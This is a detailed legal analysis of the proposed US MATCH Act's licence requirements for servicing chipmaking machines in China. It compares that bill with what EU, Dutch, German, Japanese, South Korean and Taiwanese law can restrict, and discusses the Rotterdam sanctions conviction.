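On a literal reading, the Netherlands could pass the test at day 240 without controlling repairs to less important machines at an advanced factory, such as a basic cleaning tool that China can make itself. But if the United States had to act alone, its own licence requirement would cover servicing of that tool. The officials would also have to certify in the annual report to Congress that servicing of all applicable items at key factories needs a US or allied licence. An ally could therefore pass the test and still leave the officials unable to certify this.

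### Which factories and machines would it cover?

The June amendment covers these facilities:

- factories in China or another country of concern that make advanced-node chips
- facilities of SMIC, the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, and their affiliates, if US end-use or end-user controls already applied to the company on 1 January 2026
- facilities of companies that make chipmaking equipment and have their headquarters or ultimate parent in a country of concern

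The entry for SMIC, CXMT and YMTC applies regardless of what a particular factory makes, so SMIC's 28-nanometre factories would lose the easier treatment they get under the current factory rule. The Act would also extend servicing controls to Chinese toolmakers. The chip notice applies to factories that make chips, but a Chinese toolmaker may keep foreign machines for testing its own products, and servicing those machines would require a licence.

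The U.S. House of Representatives draft behind the April bill, stamped 27 March, also named Huawei and Hua Hong, and it covered any facility that the listed companies had ever owned or controlled. Signing a joint research agreement with a listed company could bring another company's factories under the controls. The June text dropped all of this, but it would still cover a Hua Hong factory if it made advanced chips.

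The drafts exempt a foreign-owned factory only if it exists on the day the bill becomes law and a company based outside the countries of concern continues to own and operate it. A South Korean memory maker could therefore keep servicing its present factory in China without a licence under the act. The exemption would not cover a new factory the company built there in 2028, and would end for the present factory if the company sold it to a Chinese buyer. Stan's summary of the December text does not describe these conditions.

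"Countrywide controls", as the June amendment defines them, would require a licence to service key equipment anywhere in a country of concern, even outside the key factories. The equipment must include at least everything in entries 3B001 and 3B002 of the US control list, and certain lithography machines from 3B993. Foreign toolmakers could therefore need a licence to repair immersion lithography machines at a Chinese-owned factory that makes only older chips. By contrast, the chip notice generally does not restrict Americans from servicing machines at such factories.

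It is unclear whether the MATCH Act's countrywide controls would cover machines already in China. If the United States acted alone, it would apply these controls to key equipment "exported or re-exported from" countries that had not matched U.S. controls. That phrase could mean any machine that came from such a country, or only machines shipped after the rule took effect. The separate requirement for key factories avoids this ambiguity because it covers items "located in" them.

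### Could the government delay or reverse the controls?

A waiver would postpone the certification deadline once, but would not exempt any company or factory. Under the June amendment, the Commerce Secretary could add up to 60 days, for a maximum of 300. The April bill allowed 90 extra days, but only if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agreed.

To grant the waiver, the Secretary would have to certify that the delay was in the national security interest even though China might use it to stockpile machines. The Secretary would also have to certify that at least one allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls as strict as the American ones. A promise to begin talks would not be enough. The June amendment also forbids using the waiver in a way that would leave allies with weaker controls or harm American companies' technological lead.

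Once an ally had matched the controls, the officials could end the US controls on items from that country. They would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own controls. The June amendment added that an ally can weaken its controls through "licensing administration policies or practices", which is aimed at a government that keeps the rule in law but approves most license applications.

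What that means for servicing is less clear. The June text sets no policy of denial for service licences, so a Dutch official who approved routine repairs would not obviously be weakening anything. For exports, the ally must presume denial. The reimposition clause also orders the officials, apparently by mistake, to restore controls under the paragraph on certifying allies, when the controls are in the next paragraph. The April bill has the same error.

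### Would it control the person or the machine?

The key clause of the June amendment requires a licence for "all servicing of any applicable item" in a key factory. The requirement depends on where the machine is and whether it is an applicable item, not on who does the work.

An applicable item is one that "is or can be made subject to" the EAR. The drafts give some examples:

- foreign-made items that are the direct product of US technology or software, or that come from a plant or major component that is
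- foreign-made items with any controlled American content above zero per cent
- foreign-made items that contain a chip presumed to come from US technology, software or equipment

The chip example makes the definition extremely broad, because it would write into law a presumption much like the one BIS already applies to machines that contain a chip. A purely mechanical part with no American content might not qualify, but few complete machines in a modern factory are that simple.

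The words "can be made" would also extend the MATCH clause to machines that BIS has the power to bring under the EAR but has not yet. General Prohibition 10, the rule against servicing items involved in export violations, applies only if the machine is already subject to the EAR. Under the MATCH clause, a toolmaker could not avoid the restriction by showing that its machine fell outside the current direct product rules.

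The MATCH Act would control servicing as an activity, but an engineer would need no licence to work on a machine with no American link. In practice, so many machines have an American link that the Act would work much like a direct control on foreign engineers. It would also cover people and companies that current law leaves out. An American employed by ASML, whom BIS exempted from the chip notice in 2023, would need a licence. So would an American company that realigns a California-made machine without supplying parts, which would close the gap in the chip notice for machines already subject to the EAR.

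Read literally, the clause also covers the Chinese factory's own technicians, since they service the machines. BIS would probably limit the rule to outside suppliers, because it could hardly expect the technicians to get a U.S. license for routine maintenance. Without that limit, every unlicensed repair by the factory's staff could be a violation, and General Prohibition 10 might then bar foreign suppliers who knew about it from servicing the repaired machine.

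### How could BIS write the rule?

The June amendment lets the Commerce Secretary act "directly or indirectly" and suggests several methods. The direct method would be a new licence requirement for anyone who services an applicable item in a key factory. Servicing the item without a licence would itself be a violation, so BIS would not have to find an earlier violation.

An indirect method would restrict how foreign companies may use essential American components. For example, BIS might let an American supplier sell a part to a Dutch toolmaker only if the toolmaker did not service certain factories. BIS's jurisdiction would be easier to justify because the part is clearly subject to the EAR, but the method would work only on companies that need such parts.

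The amendment also mentions "clarifying" General Prohibition 10 and section 764.2, on causing or aiding violations. These provisions would be the weakest basis for a general servicing rule because both depend on an underlying violation. If a Dutch company lawfully delivered a machine in 2021 and the factory never moved or resold it, there may be no violation. BIS could use a clarification to help with smuggled or illegally transferred machines, or to tell companies that it reads "otherwise service" to include remote advice. A clarification alone could not require licences for servicing all the lawful machines already in China.

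The April bill did not mention either provision. Baumgartner's substitute for the April committee meeting added them and removed the policy of denial. The drafters may have wanted to give BIS a familiar legal basis, or to let it avoid claiming openly that it can license foreigners' labour. But if BIS relied only on those provisions, it would struggle to follow the instruction to license all servicing.

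BIS would also have to send is-informed letters to the chief executives of companies that make key equipment and components, both in allied supplier countries and in countries of concern. The letters would describe the controls and the penalties, so a Dutch toolmaker that received one could not plausibly claim not to know about the rule.

### What would change for the Dutch engineer?

The table covers the earlier example of the Dutch engineer with no US residence status who visits an advanced logic factory in China. It assumes that the June amendment has become law, that the Netherlands has not matched the controls and that BIS has used the direct method.

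| Visit | US rules in August 2026 | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| She recommends a cleaning schedule, using only Dutch know-how | No licence | Licence for servicing |
| She fits a module with 20 per cent controlled US content, shipped from the Netherlands | Generally no licence | Ban on supplying the module, and a licence for fitting it |
| She installs an American software update | Licence to supply the software | Ban on supplying the software, and a licence for installing it |
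| She works on a machine that someone moved unlawfully | Forbidden if she knows of the violation and the machine is subject to the EAR | Still forbidden in that case, and a licence needed even if she does not know |

The softer wording on servicing may matter less than it seems when a repair needs a new part, such as the module. The Commerce Secretary would have to impose controls "prohibiting" exports of applicable items from the Netherlands to the factory, and a module with any controlled American content is an applicable item. Even if BIS licensed the engineer's labour, she would have no module to install. The choice between a licence and a policy of denial would matter most for calibration, diagnosis, training and other work that needs no new parts.

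The June amendment contains no exception for existing service contracts or for repairs needed to keep a machine safe, so BIS would have to address both through its licensing decisions.

### Would the law hold up?

By passing the MATCH Act, Congress would answer the main objection to direct control under ECRA, which is that the statute refers to the activities of US persons, not foreigners. An instruction to license "all servicing" is much stronger than ECRA's general clause on necessary actions. A foreign company could still argue that the instruction covers only servicing by people BIS can already regulate, because it omits the phrase "by foreign persons", which Congress used in ECRA when it wrote about exports.

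That argument would probably fail. The act includes US controls in case foreign governments do not restrict their own companies, and it would require BIS to write to foreign executives about penalties. Neither provision makes much sense if only Americans need licences. The June amendment also extends ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review to the new section, so a company would have few ways to bring the argument to court. The objections under international law would remain, since Congress can make its meaning clear without the Netherlands' consent.

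A defendant could argue that ECRA's penalties do not apply to a servicing rule based only on the MATCH Act. The amendment directs BIS to describe those penalties in its letters, but it does not amend ECRA's list of offences, which refers to rules issued under ECRA itself. BIS would presumably cite both laws as authority for the rule, but that might revive the dispute over what ECRA allows. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

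### How strict would it be in practice?

The largest unknown is how BIS would decide applications. The April bill would have required it to refuse them. The June amendment would let it approve routine maintenance, refuse everything or treat each factory differently, and a new administration could change that policy without new legislation.

One passage in the June text could imply a stricter policy. In the annual report, the officials must certify that applications to export equipment face a presumption of denial, and that servicing applications are "reviewed under the same standard". That could mean the presumption of denial, or only that the United States and its allies must use the same standard as each other. The second reading fits better with the rest of the amendment, which mentions the presumption repeatedly for exports and never for servicing, but a government that wanted to refuse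 repairs could still rely on the first.

Another clause in the June amendment could give BIS a reason to do less. Under it, nothing in the amendment directs the officials to adopt unilateral controls under which an ally's rules would "not have the same practical effect" as American ones. Its apparent purpose is to avoid restricting American toolmakers while their foreign competitors carry on as before. But the act's fallback for allies that have not acted is itself a set of unilateral US controls. An administration reluctant to confront the Netherlands or Japan could cite the clause, especially if it doubted that it could enforce a servicing ban against their companies.

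It could also certify that allies had matched the controls when they had not quite done so, because the phrase "same practical effect" leaves room for judgement. The June amendment lets officials give Congress the certification confidentially, so competitors and the public might never see the reasoning, though members of the committees that received it could object.

The five-year limit would affect servicing more than exports. After the five years, BIS could probably keep most of the equipment controls under ECRA, which clearly covers foreigners' exports of items under US jurisdiction. Congress would probably need to pass a new act to keep the licence requirement for foreign engineers' labour.

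## What can the Netherlands and the European Union restrict under their own laws?

Under the MATCH Act, the Netherlands would have to license the servicing of key chipmaking machines in China, or the United States would do so instead. Dutch law, as it stood after its November 2025 changes, covers only part of this servicing. A company needs a licence to send many machines, parts, programs and instructions from the Netherlands to China. It generally does not need one for an engineer's work at a civilian factory, because EU law controls technical help mainly when it is connected with weapons or certain military uses.

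### What does the EU count as technical assistance?

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which has applied since 9 September 2021. It defines technical assistance as any technical help with a product, including development, manufacture, maintenance and repair. Advice, training and consulting count, whether given in person, online or by telephone. The definition therefore covers almost everything a toolmaker's service team does, including the labour that the EAR's definition of an item leaves out.

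A provider of technical assistance is any person or company that does one of the following:

- gives help from the EU to somewhere outside it
- lives or is established in a member state and gives help inside a non-EU country
- lives or is established in a member state and helps a resident of a non-EU country who is visiting the EU

Whether someone is a provider depends on residence and location, not citizenship. An Indian engineer who lives in Eindhoven is a provider when she repairs a machine in Shanghai, but a Dutch engineer who has settled in Shanghai and works for a Chinese company is not.

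This leaves a gap for toolmakers with local staff. If a Dutch company sets up a subsidiary in China and hires engineers who live there, neither the subsidiary nor its engineers would normally be providers. However, colleagues in the Netherlands who guide those engineers through a repair by video would be providers.

A provider that needs a licence applies to the member state where it is resident or established. Under Article 13 of the European Union regulation, a provider based outside the EU applies to the country from which it provides the help. An American who logs in to a Chinese machine during a visit to the Netherlands would therefore apply to the Dutch government.

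### When do the EU's catch-all rules apply?

Article 4 is the general catch-all for exports of items that are not on the EU's control list, Annex I. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority has informed it that an item is, or may be, intended for one of three purposes:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo
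- parts for military products that somebody exported from the EU illegally

An exporter who is aware of a purpose covered by Article 4 must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Under section 744.23 of the EAR, by contrast, the exporter's own knowledge is enough to trigger the licence requirement. A member state can adopt a stricter version of Article 4 that applies when an exporter has grounds to suspect such a purpose.

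Article 8 covers technical assistance for the same three purposes, but only when it relates to items on Annex I. Member states may extend it to unlisted items or to providers who have grounds to suspect one of those purposes. Article 5 contains a separate catch-all for internal repression and serious human rights violations, but it covers only cyber-surveillance products, so it does not apply to chip factories.

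None of these tests depends on how advanced a factory's chips are. For production equipment, a "military end use" means developing, making or maintaining products on a member state's military list. A factory that made guidance electronics designed for a missile could meet that test, but one that made phone processors would not. That would probably not change if the army bought some of the phones.

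The weapons test gives a government more discretion, because it only requires that an item "may be" intended for such a use. A Dutch minister could use the American argument that advanced chips help with nuclear modelling. But the regulation refers to the intended use of the items in question, which seems to require some evidence about the particular machine or factory. The Dutch government based its chip equipment rules on a different article, which requires no such evidence.

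Article 8 also has an important exemption for servicing. Even after a notice from the government, a provider needs no licence for the minimum help necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair an item "for which an export authorisation has been issued". If the government licensed a machine in 2024 and later learned that the factory was supplying a weapons programme, Article 8 would not let it stop routine repairs. Oddly, the exemption would not cover repairs to a similar machine that the factory bought in 2019, when the export needed no licence.

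### Does the 1989 arms embargo on China count?

The military catch-all applies only to countries under an arms embargo, and it is unclear whether China is one of them. On 27 June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, European Community leaders meeting in Madrid called for an end to military cooperation and "an embargo on trade in arms with China". Their declaration did not list the products it covered, and they never turned it into a detailed EU legal act.

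Regulation 2021/821 defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. The Madrid declaration came from the European Council, where heads of government meet. That is a different body from the Council, where ministers adopt laws. On the wording alone, China therefore falls outside the military catch-all.

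The other reading can be defended. European governments still describe the 1989 measure as an arms embargo, and it would be strange if a rule about helping to make weapons did not cover a country to which they refuse to sell them. A national authority that took this view could send a company a notice, which the company would then have to challenge in court. The company would have the better textual argument, because the drafters listed the kinds of embargo that count.

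The dispute matters less for chipmaking than it seems, because even if China did count, a government would still need to connect the machine or service with military products. The United States avoids both problems by naming China in its regulations and making advanced chip production itself the trigger for controls.

### What can a member state add?

Article 9 lets a member state prohibit exports of unlisted dual-use items, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. The state does not have to show that a particular buyer has military plans. It must notify the European Commission and the other member states of the measure, and the Commission publishes the national lists.

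Article 10 lets other member states rely on such a list. Suppose a German supplier sends a specially designed part directly from Germany to China. A Dutch rule on exports from the Netherlands does not cover that shipment. If the part is on the published Dutch list, however, the German authority can require a licence by informing the supplier that the part may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. This requirement applies only if German officials know about the shipment and decide to act.

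Both articles concern the "export" of items. The European Union definition of export includes sending software or technology electronically and describing technology over the telephone, but not fitting a part or cleaning a lens. The regulation deals with that work in Article 8, which has no general public-security power like the one in Article 9.

### What have the Dutch put on their list?

The Netherlands first used Article 9 for chipmaking equipment in 2023, after reaching an understanding with the United States and Japan. The order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), took effect on 1 September. It required a licence to export six categories of equipment, along with specially designed parts, software and technology, from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the EU. The categories included several deposition tools and the most precise immersion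 DUV machines.

The order identifies DUV machines by performance instead of model name. One test is the smallest feature a machine can print, which must be 45 nanometres or less. The government calculates it like this:

smallest feature = wavelength of the light × 0.25 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. A typical immersion machine uses light of 193 nanometres and has an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36 nanometres. A dry machine with the same light and an aperture of 0.93 gives about 52 nanometres, so it falls outside the rule.

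The other test is overlay, which is how accurately the machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath it. In 2023 the order covered DUV machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added those between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres from 7 September 2024. This extended the controls to older immersion machines that were still useful for advanced chips.

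The government promised to judge each application for these exports separately rather than ban them, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). It expected nine applications for the extra machines at first and then five a year. Those numbers are surprisingly small if every spare part needs its own application, but easier to explain if companies use global licences. A global licence can cover many shipments to named customers or countries and normally lasts up to two years.

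The next expansion took effect on 1 April 2025. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added more deposition and cleaning tools, inspection and measuring machines, and software that optimises lithography patterns. It also added equipment that raises the output of a listed DUV machine by at least 1 per cent. On a machine that processes 250 wafers an hour, an upgrade that added three wafers an hour would meet this threshold.

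The same order gave the controls on software and technology a firmer legal basis. In December 2024 the Dutch parliament had amended the Strategic Services Act so that the minister could restrict electronic transfers for reasons of public security. The amending law, Staatsblad's *Wet van 11 december 2024 tot wijziging van de Wet strategische diensten* (2024), does not give the minister the same power over technical assistance.

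A further change in November 2025 mostly moved controls from the Dutch list to the EU's list, Annex I. Under Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), DUV machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less moved to Annex I with effect from 15 November. Those between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres stayed on the Dutch list. In March 2026 the government withdrew a general export licence that the transfer had made unnecessary (Staatscourant, 2026).

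Article 8 automatically covers technical assistance, such as servicing, only for items on Annex I, so the transfer brought help with the more precise DUV machines under the article in November 2025. To cover help with the machines that remain on the Dutch list, the Netherlands would have to use its option to extend the article. The Dutch act mentions that option, but it spells out a licence requirement only for brokering unlisted items, not for technical assistance with them.

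### Does an engineer need a Dutch licence?

The Dutch equipment rules do not require a licence for labour, but they can affect a repair because the engineer may need a part, a program or instructions from the Netherlands.

For most of the listed production machines, a company needs a licence to export specially designed components, but usually not an ordinary valve or hose. The list also names inspection and measuring machines, but it has no matching entries for their specially designed parts or for the software and know-how used to maintain the machines.

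The Dutch list adopts the general notes on software and technology in Annex I. These exempt the minimum that a customer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair a machine "whose export has been authorised". The software exemption covers ready-to-run code but not source code.

Read literally, this exemption does not cover a machine exported before the rules began, because its export needed no authorisation and received none. Suppose a factory bought an immersion machine with an overlay of 2 nanometres in 2021. That machine is now on the list, so a software update for it would require a licence. The same update would need no licence if the factory had bought the machine under licence in 2025. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that companies could export and maintain these machines without a licence before September 2024, which suggests that the new rules affected maintenance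 too.

The table applies this reading to a machine of that kind, assuming that the factory is civilian, the service company is Dutch and the government has not sent the company a notice.

| What the company does | Machine exported under licence in 2025 | Machine exported without a licence in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a specially designed part from the Netherlands | Licence | Licence |
| Sends an ordinary valve | Generally no licence | Generally no licence |
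| Sends the minimum software for a repair | No licence | Probably a licence |
| Sends software that improves the machine | Licence | Licence |
| Emails the minimum repair instructions | No licence | Possibly a licence |
| Explains the repair at the factory, from memory | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |
| Repairs and realigns the machine | No licence | No licence |

It is unclear whether the list covers the emailed instructions, because it includes only technology "required" for a machine's development, production or use. Annex I uses "required" to mean the know-how responsible for the performance that put the machine on the list. A method for aligning layers to within 2 nanometres would probably qualify, but advice to clean a filter more often would not.

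A second doubt is whether instructions for a single repair count as "use" technology. Like the EAR, Annex I defines "use" as six activities taken together, and repair is only one of them, so on a strict reading the instructions might not qualify.

The definition of an export covers emailing instructions but not explaining them in person. An engineer who describes controlled technology over the telephone from Eindhoven is exporting it. If she flies to Shanghai and explains it from memory, she is giving technical assistance and needs a licence only if there is a link to weapons or a relevant military use. Taking the manual with her would also be an export.

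### Could the Dutch government restrict the repair itself?

Dutch law already restricts help with weapons. The Strategic Services Act, as it stood in November 2023 (Wettenbank, *Wet strategische diensten*, 2024), bans technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction unless the minister grants an exemption, even if the help doesn't involve a listed machine. The act also bans help with military goods for users in countries under an arms embargo, but it uses the EU's definition of an embargo, so the doubt about China applies here too. The December 2024 amendment did not change these provisions.

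Both bans apply to Dutch citizens abroad and to foreign residents of the Netherlands who break the rules elsewhere. Dutch law can therefore apply to a Dutch engineer in Shanghai who helps a nuclear weapons programme, but the act contains no equivalent ban for advanced civilian chips.

It would be difficult under EU law for the Netherlands to pass a wider restriction of its own. According to the preamble to Regulation 2021/821, technical assistance that involves crossing a border falls under the EU's powers over trade policy, where member states can make laws only if the EU allows them to. Article 8 allows national additions only for the purposes in Article 4. The Dutch government could argue that public security justifies a wider rule. But the main security exception in the EU treaties concerns trade in arms, and a toolmaker would have good grounds to challenge a ban on repairing civilian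 machines.

The safer method is for the government to use the export licences it already controls. It could refuse licences for parts and software going to particular factories, which would eventually stop many repairs without regulating the engineer. It can also attach conditions to a licence for a new machine, or withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy. But it has no such conditions to enforce for machines that left years ago without a licence, and it cannot use an export licence to control parts that are already in a Chinese warehouse.

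This might be enough for the MATCH Act, whose drafts would accept allied controls with "the same practical effect" as American ones, though it would be least effective for calibration, diagnosis and advice, which need few parts. The Dutch government showed little wish to go further. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the American bill went "far, far too far".

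### How do Germany's rules differ?

Germany has regulated technical assistance in more detail than the Netherlands. The 2013 version of its Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance has separate sections on assistance abroad and inside Germany. Germans and German residents need a licence for assistance in a non-EU country if the export control office, BAFA, has informed them of a link to weapons of mass destruction, or to a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. Those who already know of such a link must report it to BAFA and wait for its decision. Another section covers assistance with nuclear facilities in certain countries.

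These provisions apply to German citizens wherever they live, whereas the EU regulation applies only to people who live in the EU or give help from within it. They also depend on the purpose of the help, so they can apply even if the machine is not on a control list.

Article 8 of the EU regulation does not apply to a German citizen who has moved to Shanghai and repairs an unlisted etching machine in a factory that makes parts for military radar. The German section on military end use could apply to him if China counts as a country under an arms embargo. The Dutch ban would be harder to apply to a Dutch engineer in the same position, because it covers help intended for military goods, and the etching machine is not a military good.

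Since September 2021, the EU regulation has taken precedence over the German provisions where they overlap. The German provisions share the regulation's main limit, which is that neither covers a repair at an advanced chip factory with no known link to weapons or a military end use.

### What happened in the Rotterdam case?

Sanctions can restrict much more. On 10 July 2025, the District Court of Rotterdam convicted a Russian engineer of breaking the EU's sanctions against Russia by passing on chip know-how. He had worked in the Dutch chip industry from 2015 to 2024, including at ASML and the chipmaker NXP, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch Court Sentences Russian to 3 Years for Sharing Microchip Technology* (2025).

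Prosecutors alleged that he had copied technical files from the two companies and planned to hand them to a Russian intelligence agent in Moscow. The court convicted him on narrower grounds, finding that he had provided technical assistance to a person in Russia, or for use there, by sharing files about chip manufacturing through Google Drive and Telegram between January 2023 and August 2024. It acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks, according to *Netherlands* (2025), a summary by the law firm Duane Morris. It also acquitted him of receiving payment, Newsday reported.

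He was sentenced to three years in prison, less time already spent in custody. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, a legal guide, says he was convicted of both supplying controlled information and providing technical assistance.

The Russia sanctions define technical assistance in almost the same words as Regulation 2021/821, but the ban has a different trigger. Since February 2022, the sanctions have generally prohibited technical assistance related to dual-use goods and technology for anyone in Russia, or for use there. Prosecutors do not need to prove a link to a weapon or a military factory, and the government does not have to warn the engineer first. The sanctions also bind EU citizens outside the EU.

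If the engineer had sent the same files to a civilian chip factory in China, he might still have broken the export rules, because emailing listed technology requires a licence. But advising the factory in person or repairing its machines would not have been an offence under the dual-use rules. To ban that work, as it has for Russia, the EU would need new sanctions on China, and all 27 member governments would have to agree to them.

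## What can Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and China restrict?

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom are in much the same position as the Netherlands, whose law can stop many parts and programs from reaching a Chinese chip factory but generally cannot stop engineers from repairing machines there. As of early 2025, none of the four required a licence simply for repairing a machine at an advanced chip factory in China. South Korea and Taiwan restrict what their engineers may do for Chinese companies, but mainly through laws on industrial secrets, recruitment and travel.

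China has written a broader rule for rare earths. In October 2025 it barred its citizens, wherever they were, from giving substantial help to foreign producers without a licence. It suspended the rule a month later, and as of 10 November 2026 the suspension was due to last until 10 January 2027.

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, CSIS, March 2025) compares most of these systems. It found that the allies it surveyed controlled services only for uses connected with weapons of mass destruction. These allies have not adopted the American view that helping an advanced Chinese chip factory could support such weapons.

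BIS exempted Americans who work at companies such as Tokyo Electron from the chip notice partly because allied governments had suitable controls of their own or might adopt them. According to CSIS, none of the allies it surveyed had adopted such controls by March 2025, which weakens that reason for the exemption.

### Does Japan control repairs or only know-how?

Japan's main law is the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, first passed in 1949. Article 48 covers exports of goods, and Article 25 covers transfers of technology. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issues the licences.

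METI counts instruction, training and consulting as ways of providing technology. A Tokyo Electron engineer who teaches Chinese technicians a controlled procedure needs a licence, even if she explains it from memory in Shanghai. EU law would probably not require a licence for the same conversation. If she only cleans and realigns a machine, without explaining anything, she provides no technology, and Japan's ordinary controls do not cover her work.

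Whether a procedure is controlled depends mostly on Japan's list. In March 2023 the government announced that it would add 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment, and the controls began that July. They do not single out China, and Japanese officials reportedly did not plan to deny license applications by default. In September 2024 Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for making gate-all-around transistors, an advanced design in which the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel. In January 2025 METI proposed adding 21 more items. Even so, CSIS reports that about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024 went to China.

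Japan also has a catch-all for unlisted items that could be used for weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons. It revised the rules on conventional weapons in 2025, after a Cabinet decision that METI dates to 4 April. Previously, an exporter sending an unlisted item to China needed a licence under those rules only if METI had sent it a notice. Since 9 October 2025, exporters of the more sensitive unlisted items have had to judge the risk themselves.

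Japan's revision divides unlisted items into two categories by risk, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). Affected goods include machine tools, integrated circuits and drone parts, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. An exporter who finds a significant risk that such an item will be used to develop conventional weapons must get a licence before exporting it. Japan amended its orders on both goods and technology, according to *Japan*, from the trade policy database Global Trade Alert. The new test therefore appears to cover unlisted know-how too.

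To help exporters, METI (2025) publishes a list of foreign organisations that may be involved in weapons work. In September 2025 it extended the list to conventional weapons. It added 87 organisations, bringing the total to 835 in 15 countries and regions, according to MLex's *Japan adds 87 entities to export control list over WMD, arms concerns* (2025). The catch-all still depends on a link to weapons, so it would not cover a factory merely because its chips were advanced.

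Article 25 also lets Japanese ministers require a licence for "service transactions" between residents and non-residents, which the act defines to include deals for labour. Ministers may use this power to carry out international commitments, to contribute to international peace efforts, or after the Cabinet decides that Japan's peace and security require it. Japan has used it for sanctions, including limits on some professional services for Russia. It could probably also require licences for repairs at Chinese chip factories without passing a new law, although the Cabinet would have to justify treating those repairs as a security matter.

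Japanese controls mostly depend on residence rather than nationality. They can apply to a resident of Japan on a business trip and to staff acting abroad for a Japanese company. A Japanese citizen who moves to China to work for the memory maker CXMT generally becomes a non-resident. He would need a licence to take controlled documents out of Japan, but the government has much less control over what he does after he settles in China.

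Companies can also work through foreign subsidiaries. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese firms responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal. A toolmaker might similarly serve Chinese factories through a Chinese subsidiary with local engineers, as long as nobody in Japan supplied controlled parts or know-how.

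### How does South Korea stop engineers from taking know-how to China?

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires licences for listed dual-use goods and technology. According to CSIS, South Korea's catch-all covers unlisted items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, and its controls on services are also limited to weapons of mass destruction.

The act treats a transfer of listed technology from a Korean national or company to a foreigner as an export, whether it happens in South Korea or elsewhere. A Korean engineer living in Shanghai could therefore need a licence to teach a listed process to a Chinese colleague, but would not need one to replace a worn seal.

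Until August 2024, the South Korean government could generally list only items that the established international export control groups had agreed to control. An amendment that month allowed it to adopt controls with a smaller group of countries. In December 2024, BIS applied its direct product rules to South Korean chipmaking equipment after deciding that the country lacked equivalent controls. As of March 2025, South Korea had not used its new power to match the Dutch and Japanese equipment controls.

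A separate law, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, has had more effect on engineers. It protects "national core technologies", of which there were 76 in March 2025. Companies need government approval to export these technologies, and the government can review foreign investment in companies that hold them. Neither power requires a link to weapons. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, reported that South Korea had often used the act to stop transfers to China that threatened the competitiveness of Korean companies.

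In South Korea, leaking a national core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 raised the maximum fine to 6.5 billion won and made intent easier to prove. Prosecutors previously had to show that the person's purpose was for the technology to be used abroad, but now they only have to show that the person knew it would be.

In one case, prosecutors charged a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim, who had joined CXMT, in January 2024 with leaking Samsung's process for making 18-nanometre DRAM. In February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him at first instance to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won.

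In September 2024 police arrested two other former Samsung employees and accused them of trying to steal trade secrets worth about $3.2 billion for a Chinese chipmaker, CSIS reports. The arrests do not establish guilt, and the figure is an estimate of the secrets' value, not of what the men received.

The court convicted Kim of leaking Samsung's technology, not of taking the job. An engineer who joins CXMT and uses only general skills does not break the act, and neither does one who repairs a Dutch machine using the manufacturer's manual. A 2022 law on strategic industries addresses employment more directly by allowing companies to designate key specialists and sign agreements with them that limit their moves to foreign competitors. Those agreements protect the employer, so they do not stop a toolmaker from sending its own staff to service a Chinese factory.

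### Why does Taiwan regulate jobs and travel?

Taiwan's export controls, which come from its Foreign Trade Act, include a catch-all for weapons of mass destruction. CSIS records no Taiwanese controls on services. On goods, Taiwan is stricter than most American allies in that it names China as a restricted destination for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment, whereas Dutch and Japanese controls officially do not single out any country. In June 2025 Taiwan also added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted organisations, so Taiwanese companies need a licence to send them controlled goods.

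Taiwan's greatest concern is losing engineers to Chinese companies, which can offer them a shared language and much higher pay. An experienced process engineer's knowledge may be worth more than any exported machine. The government therefore uses several laws to restrict who may recruit engineers, where they may travel and what they may disclose.

Taiwan's law on relations with mainland China bars mainland companies from doing business in Taiwan without permission, which includes opening an office to recruit engineers. Since 2022 the maximum penalty has been three years in prison and a fine of NT$15 million. In April 2021 the labour ministry also told recruitment firms to remove advertisements for jobs in mainland China. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for illegal recruitment. It alleged that one of them, SMIC, had used a company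 in Samoa to disguise its presence.

Under travel restrictions that Taiwan announced in June 2022, people who work on national core technologies or receive significant government funding must go through a review before travelling to China, according to CSIS. These technologies include methods for making chips at 14 nanometres and below. The rule is unusual because it can delay an engineer who carries no documents and does not plan to reveal anything. But it is designed for people with access to sensitive Taiwanese technology, and would not cover every technician who services imported machines.

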